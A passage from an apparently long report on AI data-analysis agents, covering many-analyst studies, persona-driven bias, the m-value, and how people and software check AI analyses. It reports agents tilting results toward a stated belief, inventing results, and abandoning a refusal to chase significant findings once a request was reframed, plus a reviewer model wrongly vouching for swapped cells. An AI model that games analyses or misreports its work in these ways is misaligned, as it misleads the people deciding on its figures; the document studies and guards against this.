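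Researchers have tested how much such choices can change a result by giving many teams the same data and the same question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2018 study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, which means dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than light-skinned players, to 2.93, which means they had almost three times the odds.

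In a later study, 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. The organisers recorded the teams' choices to try to explain why their results differed, but about 95% of the variation remained unexplained. Such projects take months or years to coordinate, so researchers seldom run them, and no firm would run one for a routine question such as what its opening hours should be.

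### AI analysts disagree too

Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents, which analysed the red-card data and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and the other from US election surveys, which the agents used to test a hypothesis about television news and people's political views. The researchers fixed the estimand for each question, so agents could not disagree merely because they had calculated different quantities. Each agent still chose how to clean the data, which factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

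They ran four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, and gave each agent one of five personas, meaning instructions that set its attitude to the hypothesis. A separate agent then audited every run. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models that did the analyses, but had its own instructions. The auditor read the whole transcript, including the code and outputs, and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or missing measures of uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed:

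| Persona | Attitude to the hypothesis | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Neutral | 23% |
| Positive | Probably true | 22% |
| Confirmation seeking | Look for analyses that support it | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | Find support above all else | 57% |

Agents with the same data, hypothesis and estimand still disagreed. In the election surveys, even runs that passed the audit differed on the direction of the effect. Results also varied with the persona. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 points for the programming trial. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

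The largest shift came from the randomised trial. Random assignment avoids many arguments about whether two groups are comparable, but the agents evidently still had enough other choices to shift the result. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the shifts differ because the underlying effects differ in strength.

A more detailed specification can reduce the disagreement. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so for that analysis, the choices the team had not written down had little effect on the result. A firm could test one of its own reports in the same way. A wide spread in the estimates would show that the written method leaves too many choices unspecified.

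Having agents review each other's work is a less reliable remedy. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeats a many-analyst study from finance with AI agents and measures nonstandard errors, the differences in results that come from the analysts rather than from chance in the data. The agents did not settle on one best method, and AI peer review did not eliminate the differences. Where results converged, the agents appeared to be imitating examples they had seen. Agreement among agents that have read the same model answer is therefore much weaker evidence than independent agreement.

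### What a prior belief does to an analysis

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded how such differences develop. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration changes public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants much looser ones. They gave both personas the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell either to reach a particular result.

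Each agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6, worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. The team ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, 160 in all.

For immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams whose views on immigration were on record. Both estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points in the same direction, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times as large as the human one.

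The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposite conclusions. The 0.8-point gap between them must have come from the agents' choices alone.

Miao and colleagues found that the gap grew in two ways. In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions, but their results diverged over the following rounds because they explored different kinds of analysis. Each agent then tended to choose a main finding that suited its belief better than the average result from its last round.

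The agents' written reasoning shows how the drift can happen without obvious misconduct. Two agents ran nearly the same simple model, and both found that more immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent accepted this as consistent evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to adjust for them. That adjustment is respectable, and a statistician might well have recommended it to both agents, but applying the extra scrutiny only to the unwelcome result was biased.

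Some choices had a large effect on the conclusion. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, or as a flow, arrivals minus departures. After adjustment for other choices, analyses that used flows had 5.3 times the odds of a positive conclusion, while those that used stocks had 0.11 times the odds. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Someone who read only one report would see a standard measure of immigration and have no reason to object to it.

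### What reviewers can see

Miao and colleagues had a different agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.4, check each final analysis for errors serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the figures above come only from those. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposed personas on any question.

The researchers also gave 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per analysis, without revealing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%). But reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40.

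These pass rates support the claim that experts find most of the chosen methods acceptable, but they do not establish that the programs were free of silent errors. Before the review, another agent had checked each final script and repaired faulty methods of calculating uncertainty. The reviewers then judged a structured summary of the outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical model, which gave them about as much information as a published paper would. They did not check the code, so they would have missed errors such as an order counted twice.

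Bertran and colleagues' auditor could see the whole transcript, and it rejected confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as neutral ones. It found that agents had searched through many specifications and overstated their findings. Miao and colleagues' reviewers had no such record. The agents also received different instructions in the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't prove that the transcripts explain the different results. But as with the discount email, a reader can't tell from the finished analysis alone what else the agent tried.

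The search is also fast and cheap. One agent ran 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. A human analyst would need days to try 100 versions of the opening-hours comparison, and might have to explain to colleagues what the work was for. With an AI analytics tool, the manager could run the same search in less than an hour, perhaps without knowing it had happened.

### How much pressure it takes

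It is unclear whether an ordinary user's hopes are enough to change an analysis. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises the findings. Both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a user directly asked for significant results, the agents refused and described the request as scientific misconduct. But one reframing of the request overcame the refusals, and the agents searched systematically for larger effects. They inflated the results most where the research design left the most analytical choices open.

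Bertran and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Agents that expected the hypothesis to be true differed only modestly from those that expected it to be false, and the large shifts came from instructions to look for support. A manager would then do little harm by mentioning that the longer hours were their own idea, but could do a lot by repeatedly asking for a better number.

Miao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stated belief was enough to shift the agents' results. Their personas held strong views, and the instructions reminded the agents of those views in every round. The agents also had to run 100 models and then choose one, which gave even a small preference many opportunities to affect the result. These differences may explain the conflicting findings, but no experiment has tested them separately. The freedom to choose the estimand is probably not the main reason, since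 Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed it in advance.

A user's wording can also distort the report after the analysis is finished. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results, so that it could not change any numbers, and varied the instructions. In their experiment a language model acting as judge compared each of 480 responses with the correct interpretation:

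| What the results contained | Neutral request | Request for harsh criticism | Request to find positive signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% wrong | 97% wrong | 3% wrong |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to settle the question | 3% | 70% | 100% |
| An apparent effect that another factor explained | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Flattery doesn't fully explain the 100%, because in most of those responses the model declined to claim a positive effect. It instead stated too confidently that there was no effect, when the study was too small to tell. The 97% came from telling the model to be as critical as possible, which a careful user might do as a safeguard. In this experiment, that instruction led the model to dismiss a real effect on grounds such as the sample size. Asking for a plain, honest assessment worked much better, with errors in 13%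 of responses about the small study and none elsewhere.

### The m-value

A p-value takes the analysis as given and deals with chance in the data. Miao and colleagues separate that source of uncertainty from the choice of analysis with a standard formula:

Var(β̂) = E_A[Var_D(β̂ | A)] + Var_A(E_D[β̂ | A])

Here β̂ is the estimate, D is the data and A is the analysis. The term that contains Var_D is how much the estimate would vary if an analyst repeated one analysis on fresh samples of data, averaged over analyses. The term that begins with Var_A is the variation between analyses, which ordinary margins of error don't include.

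Their proposed measure, the m-value (short for multiverse value), shows how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. It is

m(t₀) = 2 × min{ Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀) }

where t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. In practice, an analyst counts the share of logged analyses at or below the reported result and the share at or above it, takes the smaller and doubles it.

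Suppose the shop chain's tool logs 100 defensible analyses and reports +5%, and four of the 100 give +5% or more. The smaller share is 0.04, and doubling it gives an m of 0.08. The doubling allows for equally extreme results in the other direction, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value. If the manager had committed in advance to testing only for an increase, the one-sided m of 0.04 would apply. Only the one-sided value is below the customary limit of 0.05.

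A hundred analyses also give only a rough estimate. If they were independent, the standard error of m would be 2 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100), or about 0.04, half the estimate. Analyses from the same agent are not independent, because each round builds on the last, so the true uncertainty is larger. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole agent runs instead of single analyses.

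In the full procedure, called Agentic Bootstrap, a language model writes opposed and neutral personas for a question, agents with those personas run and log many analyses, and a reviewer removes the ones with major errors. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced more than 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 remained after review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval, so a reader who relied on the margin of error in one report would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

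The researchers then calculated m for 897 analyses by the human teams. If those had been random draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would have been below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant human analyses, 40% were below 0.05. Because significant results are likely to be extreme, it is fairer to compare that 40% with the share among the agents' own significant analyses, which was 16.7%, than with 5%.

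Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It could also partly reflect real differences in expertise or taste. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and a good analysis can easily look extreme if no agent produced it.

A small m-value therefore doesn't make a result wrong. In OpenAI's case of the faulty connector log, correcting for the missing records would have shown no real dip. If 96 of 100 agents had overlooked the fault, the four that found it would have been the outliers. A large m-value doesn't guarantee that a result is right either, because all the analyses may contain the same mistake. A manager can use the measure to spot an unusual figure, but someone then has to find out why it is unusual.

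### Who decides which analyses belong in the set

An m-value depends on the set of analyses behind it. Suppose someone adds 100 more analyses of the opening hours, from agents that expect longer hours to work, and 20 of these give +5% or more. Now 24 of 200 analyses are at least that high, and m rises from 0.08 to 0.24, although the shops, the sales and the reported figure have not changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and define the m-value only relative to a declared set. When they rebuilt the immigration set with Codex, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 limit, which is reassuring. But Codex worked under much the same instructions to vary seven kinds of choice, so how often a choice appears in the set may reflect those instructions more than its merit.

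Which analyses are kept also depends on who reviews them. The human experts agreed so little that a different panel would have kept different analyses. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran each published paper through its agents once and had a single AI auditor rate the options. It states that nobody knows how much the list of choices, the ratings or the outcomes would change with other agents.

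Balaji and colleagues tried to find the choices without deciding in advance what to look for. Their system, ForkSCOPE, reads finished programs and extracts each analytical choice together with the lines of code that implement it. It merges different descriptions of the same choice, then groups rival choices into forks. Two choices belong to different forks if one competent analyst could sensibly make both in the same program; otherwise they are alternatives at the same fork. In the shop example, leaving out the heatwave and using only city-centre shops belong to different forks, because an analyst can do both.

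They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the red-card data and 19 programs by the original human teams, and found 317 forks. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' choices into a fixed list of 21 categories, but 33% of the 1,120 choices they extracted fitted none of them. A researcher who varied only the listed choices would have reported too narrow a range of results. Reading the written reports would not have revealed all the missing choices, because the AI analysts' reports mentioned only about 64% of the choices in their code, and the human teams' reports about 53%.

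Most of the 317 forks hardly matter, because only a few analyses reach them. Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and genuinely split there. Seventeen forks qualified. Even with only two options at each, they allow 131,072 (2¹⁷) combinations, so a tool could only sample them. The choice of how to calculate standard errors was the fork most closely linked to whether an analysis found bias, and few managers would think to ask about it. That link is a correlation, because nobody assigned the choices at random.

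When the researchers repeated the grouping on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. But in two complete builds, every fork that more than ten analyses reached in one build appeared identically in the other. A firm could therefore hope to find the main choices in a frequent type of report, but not a complete list. Finding the forks in the 223 programs cost $804, more than the analyses did.

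Even a thorough set of alternative analyses does not establish which answer to use. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, asks: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" Choosing the most common answer is a poor solution. If 70 of 100 analyses use all 40 shops because that is the easiest comparison to program, their majority is not evidence that suburban shops are a fair comparison for city-centre ones.

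ForkSCOPE's designers suggest that a person choose a defensible option at each contested fork, and that the system check whether the choices are consistent before comparing them with similar analyses. Its viewer shows which forks affect the results but hides which way each option would move them, so that nobody can pick options to get the result they want. The designers have not yet tested this with users. The shop manager could do something similar without special software by deciding, before seeing any figures, that city-centre shops are the right comparison and that the heatwave weeks should count. The answer is then +1%, and the other three figures show how much it depends on those two decisions.

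## How well people and software catch errors in AI analyses

A check compares part of an analysis with something that could show it to be wrong, such as the original request, a second data source or a trusted total. Finding a tool's explanation clear doesn't count as a check, because a clear explanation can accompany a wrong figure.

Anyone who checks an analysis has three separate questions to answer. Suppose that a manager asks for last quarter's churn, and the tool sets out to calculate the share of customers who left for good:

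| Question | A way to fail | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what was specified? | It removes customers marked "paused", but the database marks them "on hold" | A count of the customers it removed, which is zero |
| Was the right thing specified? | The manager needed everyone who had stopped paying, including paused customers | Asking what the figure is for |
| Does the result make sense? | The report gives 65% instead of 6.5% | Last quarter's figure |

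An analysis can pass one of these tests and fail another. The shop total of $1.02 million looked reasonable even though the code had counted 200 orders twice, and correct code can still calculate the wrong quantity. Most studies of checking cover only one or two of these tests, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors the checkers had to find.

### Business users who see only the explanation

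In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten marketing and sales professionals, the kind of people such tools are mainly meant to help. All used data at work at least monthly but had no professional programming or data science experience. Each assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, wrote and ran the code. Participants saw only a description of the code's methods and results, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match the code. The experiment therefore tested only whether people could spot a bad approach or a doubtful result, not whether they could tell if the code did what the tool described.

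The conditions favoured careful checking. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. But participants caught no flaw consistently. Many of the flaws were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led directly to a bad decision were noticed by nobody.

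Several flaws could be spotted without any knowledge of statistics. In one task, the tool had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, its explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most of the participants, who were marketing professionals, missed the omission. When the tool looked for ways to maximise sales, it left out the option of spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and no participant objected.

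About 72% of the flaws participants found concerned technical content, but some of their objections were wrong, such as a suggestion that the test data should be larger than the training data. Other participants wanted evidence they could judge. The tool had reported a mean squared error of about 134 million for its sales forecasts, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error in the same units as sales, so a manager could have compared it with average weekly sales.

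Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. They divided each explanation into clearly labelled steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. Nine people saw each version of each task. For the pricing flaw, the results were:

| Version | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
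| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Clear steps probably made it easier to see that the tool had tested a single price, while the alternatives were mostly technical and may have made this harder to notice again. But with nine people per group, a gap as wide as the one between eight and four would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the comparison with the first is not exact. People did better with steps alone on three of the eight tasks and with alternatives on four, even though the flaws they found in those four had little to do with the alternatives listed. Seeing a list of options may make some readers think harder about the whole analysis.

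Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. The remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious than a price range that contains only one price.

### Analysts and people who code

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts at a large software company check analyses by an early version of ChatGPT's code-running tool. The participants could see the explanation, the code and every intermediate table. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. The study describes how the participants checked the analyses but doesn't report how often they caught the errors. The tool is now obsolete, but analysts probably still check in similar ways.

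In 41 of 52 checks, analysts began by examining what the tool had done. Once they suspected a problem, they often checked whether the numbers in the data made sense. One analyst said that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and went back to the procedure to find out why. Another checked whether a set of percentages added up to 100. Analysts who knew SQL but not Python could often work out the steps by translating them into SQL.

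Starting with the procedure is risky, however. One analyst used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the answer because it matched. The expectation contained the same mistake as the result. To avoid this, a checker has to form an expectation before reading the explanation, or get one from another source.

Many practitioners seem to skip the code. In September and October 2025, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 people who make data visualisations and asked how they verified a language model's work (*Vibe Analysis*, 2026). Eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked a few data points and five compared simple statistics, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source. Four ran the code themselves, but only two described reading through it. Some may have read code without mentioning it, so the counts don't show how common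 each habit is. But the most common methods reported were all ways of checking whether the result makes sense, and such checks can miss a wrong total that looks plausible.

According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), one earlier study reported looking at the data by eye as a successful check, and another found that it made people overconfident in incorrect results.

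*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who program with AI and found that only 25% read every line of code before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53), but they may also have been better programmers or had easier work.

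Members of the public say they check more diligently than this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they checked at least some of the time. That figure includes people who only occasionally look something up online, and it doesn't show whether they find any mistakes.

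Controlled experiments are rarer than surveys. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, gave 15 people two tasks each, such as predicting which customers would cancel, and had an agent do the programming. Five people saw the agent's raw log. Five saw summaries of its work with warnings about suspicious steps, and five used MUSE, which added buttons for questioning, verifying and revising a step. An attempt succeeded only if the finished program ran within 30 minutes and the researchers found no mistake in how it prepared the data, chose a model or tested it. Participants also stated whether they had expertise with AI agents, and the published results allow a comparison:

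| Successful attempts | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with expertise | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Everyone else | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The summaries and warnings seem to have helped the people who couldn't understand a raw log, though the groups were very small. All seven failed attempts lasted the full 30 minutes, so the displays may have helped more by saving time than by exposing errors.

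The most common type of warning, at 56%, concerned columns whose meaning the agent had assumed without checking. Participants who used MUSE mostly did not act on these warnings. They responded more readily to technical warnings with an obvious fix, such as a warning that a model had been tested on only one split of the data. This is worrying because a wrong guess about what a column means can make the resulting figure wrong, and someone who knows the business is often better placed to correct the guess than a programmer.

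None of these studies measures how often a person who reads SQL well notices when a query runs without error but gives the wrong answer. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), SQL users who worked with a language model trusted its output early on and treated its queries as a first pass to check, not to rewrite.

### When an explanation helps

Better explanations often fail to help people catch errors. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't allow this.

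Their main example is a maze. An AI claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. With this kind of help, a person can do better than either the person or the AI alone, even if the AI is often wrong, because the person discards its bad answers and solves only the mazes it got wrong.

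The same drawing can be useless for a slightly different question. If the AI claims to have found the shortest path, a valid path doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. If the drawn path crosses a wall, another route may still lead out. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on how well it fits the claim, and a longer or more honest account of the AI's reasoning may not help at all.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons from earlier research. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which makes it easier to find categories that match the results.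 Most of the tasks also involved predicting things such as criminal reoffending or house prices, where no explanation could have proved the answer.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and contradictions within an incorrect explanation each reduced reliance on wrong answers. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) suggests a reason for the increased reliance: people who receive an explanation of a likely error may inspect the sources less themselves.

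In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), nineteen students judged whether a language model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With 152 judgements of each kind, the difference is four judgements and could easily be chance, but the reasoning didn't help them much.

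A simple accuracy figure can also flatter a careless checker. If a tool is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything is right 90% of the time too. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups and average the reader's accuracy over them:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each term is the share of one group of answers that a reader judges correctly after seeing the explanation. The groups are based on how answers look without an explanation: wrong answers that look right (v₁), wrong answers that look wrong (v₂), right answers that look wrong (v₃) and right answers that look right (v₄). Someone who accepts every answer gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

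The researchers used language models as readers to apply this measure to seven other models. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing reasoning. Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence didn't help consistently. Outside information did help, for example a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the result of a fact-check.

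Fok and Weld's argument needs a qualification for data analysis, because although a description of the procedure can't prove that a total is right, it is often the only way to find out that the tool calculated the wrong thing. Two analysts in Gu and colleagues' study learned from the explanation that the tool had filtered flight data in the wrong order, and most of Virk and Liu's participants noticed the single price once the steps were clear. A manager still needs a row count to find out whether the code double-counted an order.

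Making checks easier may not be enough to get people to do them. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), easier checking did not by itself end overreliance, because people kept copying colleagues who didn't check. Checking spread when others could see it. These results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation, so they need to be tested in real offices.

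### Tests and repeated runs

Software can check every analysis without getting tired. The most direct method is to run the code on a case with a known answer. A firm could give the tool three invented orders totalling $300, one of them paid in two instalments, and see whether it returns $300 or counts that order twice and returns $400.

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted small bugs in AI-written programs for 917 students on an introductory programming course. When a program failed a test, the students saw the failing case. They were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the bug was planted than when the failure came from their own prompt. This suggests that, once a test has revealed a failure, beginners find a small bug in the code easier to fix than a badly worded prompt. The study doesn't show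 whether they would have noticed the bugs unaided.

A new business question has no known answer to check against. *TraceSQL* (2026) points out that researchers can compare a generated query with a reference, but a firm using the tool usually can't. The best substitute is a figure someone has already confirmed. Before a tool calculates this year's revenue, it can run the same code on last year's data and compare the result with the audited accounts. That would catch a wrong definition of revenue, but not a problem that began this year, such as the first customer to pay in instalments.

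The tests can be wrong too. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions when Claude wrote code for a project. Fifteen contained errors that were corrected later in the same session. Eight of those errors were in the tests and four were in the code. The method counts only errors that a failed test exposed, so it misses cases where the code and the test shared a mistake. For example, if a model writes code that wrongly allows only one payment per order, its test will probably also use orders with one payment.

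Users can also ask the tool the same question several times and distrust answers that differ. This catches mistakes that vary from run to run, but the runs will agree if the request or the data lead the model to the same mistake every time. In Hammad and Nojiri's physics test, nine of ten programs included the same unrequested filter.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compared agreement between runs with a verifier, a model that judges whether a query's calculation matches the question. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a correct query scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance:

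| Type of query | Agreement between runs | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler queries | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| Queries with arithmetic, grouping or other logic | 0.690 | 0.763 |

The verifier was better on both, but still far from reliable. At 0.755, it would rank the wrong query above the right one in about a quarter of such pairs. The study also found that the number of joins in a query barely affected how often it was right, while arithmetic, sorting and the removal of duplicates were strong signs of an error. A reviewer with little time therefore has reason to check the calculation as well as the joins. But these were test questions on prepared databases, and a firm with undocumented tables may well have more trouble with joins.

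Agreement between data sources has a similar weakness. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* is about scientific measurements collected from papers, where several papers may report the same property of a material. The 2026 study made 15% of the values in artificial datasets wrong and looked for them in two ways. In a dataset of 1,000 values, 150 of them wrong, its average rates would give:

| Method | Errors caught | Correct values flagged |
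|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sources | 87 (58%) | About 2 |
| Several kinds of check combined | About 122 (81%) | About 21 |

The combined method caught every error of unit or scale, such as grams recorded as kilograms. Most of the errors it missed were plausible values. It caught 78% of the wrong values that several sources had copied. Two sales reports that draw on the same faulty table will also agree.

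### Rules

Some facts must hold whatever the analysis finds, and a program can test them automatically. In Python, a line that begins with `assert` stops the program if its condition is false:

```python
assert joined["order_id"].is_unique
assert abs(by_region["sales"].sum() - company_total) < 1
assert 0 <= churn <= 1
```

The first line stops the program if any order appears twice after a join. The second compares the sum of the regions with the company's total, which should come from the accounts. If the program calculates that total from the same faulty table, both numbers will be wrong and the check will still pass. The third line rejects churn above 100%, which would be a false alarm if the firm's definition of churn allows it.

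Simple rules can catch errors that a language model misses. In under 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs, an AI analyst's conclusion about whether its result supported the hypothesis contradicted the direction of the effect. The AI auditor had the full transcript but didn't reliably catch these errors. A few lines of code that compared the sign of the effect with the prediction corrected every mismatch.

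Rules about method are harder to write, because the same mistake can take many forms. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small language model to answer 66 fixed questions about a piece of Python code, such as whether it calculated an average over the test data before separating them from the training data. The system found 85% of 148 bugs planted in short programs, and 58% of its warnings were correct. Another language model planted the bugs and judged the warnings, so its own errors may have affected both figures.

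Results on notebooks that people had labelled varied much more. The system found every case of one kind of data leakage, 18% of another and none of a third. It was 97.7% accurate on its own test files, but on published research code not used to develop it, 54% of its warnings were correct, according to the same judging model. A firm buying such a checker should therefore ask which mistakes it detects and how it performs on code that its makers didn't choose.

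### A second model as reviewer

A language model can look for mistakes that nobody has written a rule for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 errors planted in papers about AI, and had researchers examine 316 possible mistakes that it had flagged in 60 real ones. With Samsonau's system for comparison, the results were:

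| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single system (Litvak) | 71% | Not measured |
| Worst single system (Litvak) | 30% | Not measured |
| All systems together (Litvak) | 93% | Not measured |
| AI checker (*To Err Is Human*) | 60% | 83% |
| 66 fixed questions (Samsonau) | 85% | 58% |

The errors differed in kind and difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking, but they show that a single reviewer can easily miss three or four errors in ten. The 93% comes from pooling the systems, which also pools their false alarms, and Litvak didn't count those.

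These reviewers mostly read finished papers, whereas someone checking an analytics tool may also have its code and log. Luo and colleagues' auditor did no better than chance until it received the code and log. But more material doesn't settle every question. Miao and colleagues' AI and human reviewers passed most of a set of analyses that had reached opposite conclusions.

A reviewing model can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells that the researchers had swapped between columns or rows, and cited page numbers as evidence that they were correct. Newer models would very likely do better, but a page number or a tick beside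 a figure doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the figure against the source.

### Why two models can miss the same error

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%, and together they catch 91%. If their misses tend to coincide, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, and together catch about 80%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. Litvak found the systems' catches only partly correlated, which is why pooling them helped so much.

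In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. People also overlook missing information. Virk and Liu's participants objected more often to something on the page than to something missing, and none named a factor that the tool should have added to its sales forecast. A second model that reads the same pages has no more information than the one that wrote them, which is another reason to give it a fixed list of required checks.

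Two language models can also make the same mistake because they are trained on much of the same public text. Both may misread a column called `net_income` in a firm that uses the name for sales minus costs. A model from another company may behave differently, but it won't have this firm's definition either unless someone supplies it.

How a firm sets up the review can make this worse. If the second model reads the first one's explanation before the code, it may adopt the same interpretation, much as Gu and colleagues' analyst did. A safer review would start by giving the second model the user's original request, the firm's definitions and the row counts, let it work out what the analysis should do, and only then show it the code. This is a reasonable inference from the studies above, but none of them tested it.

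A firm can measure how well its checks work by planting errors, including a few omissions, in copies of finished reports and sending them to its reviewers along with ordinary work. It needs to plant a fair number of errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers find 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

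## From a result to a conclusion and a decision

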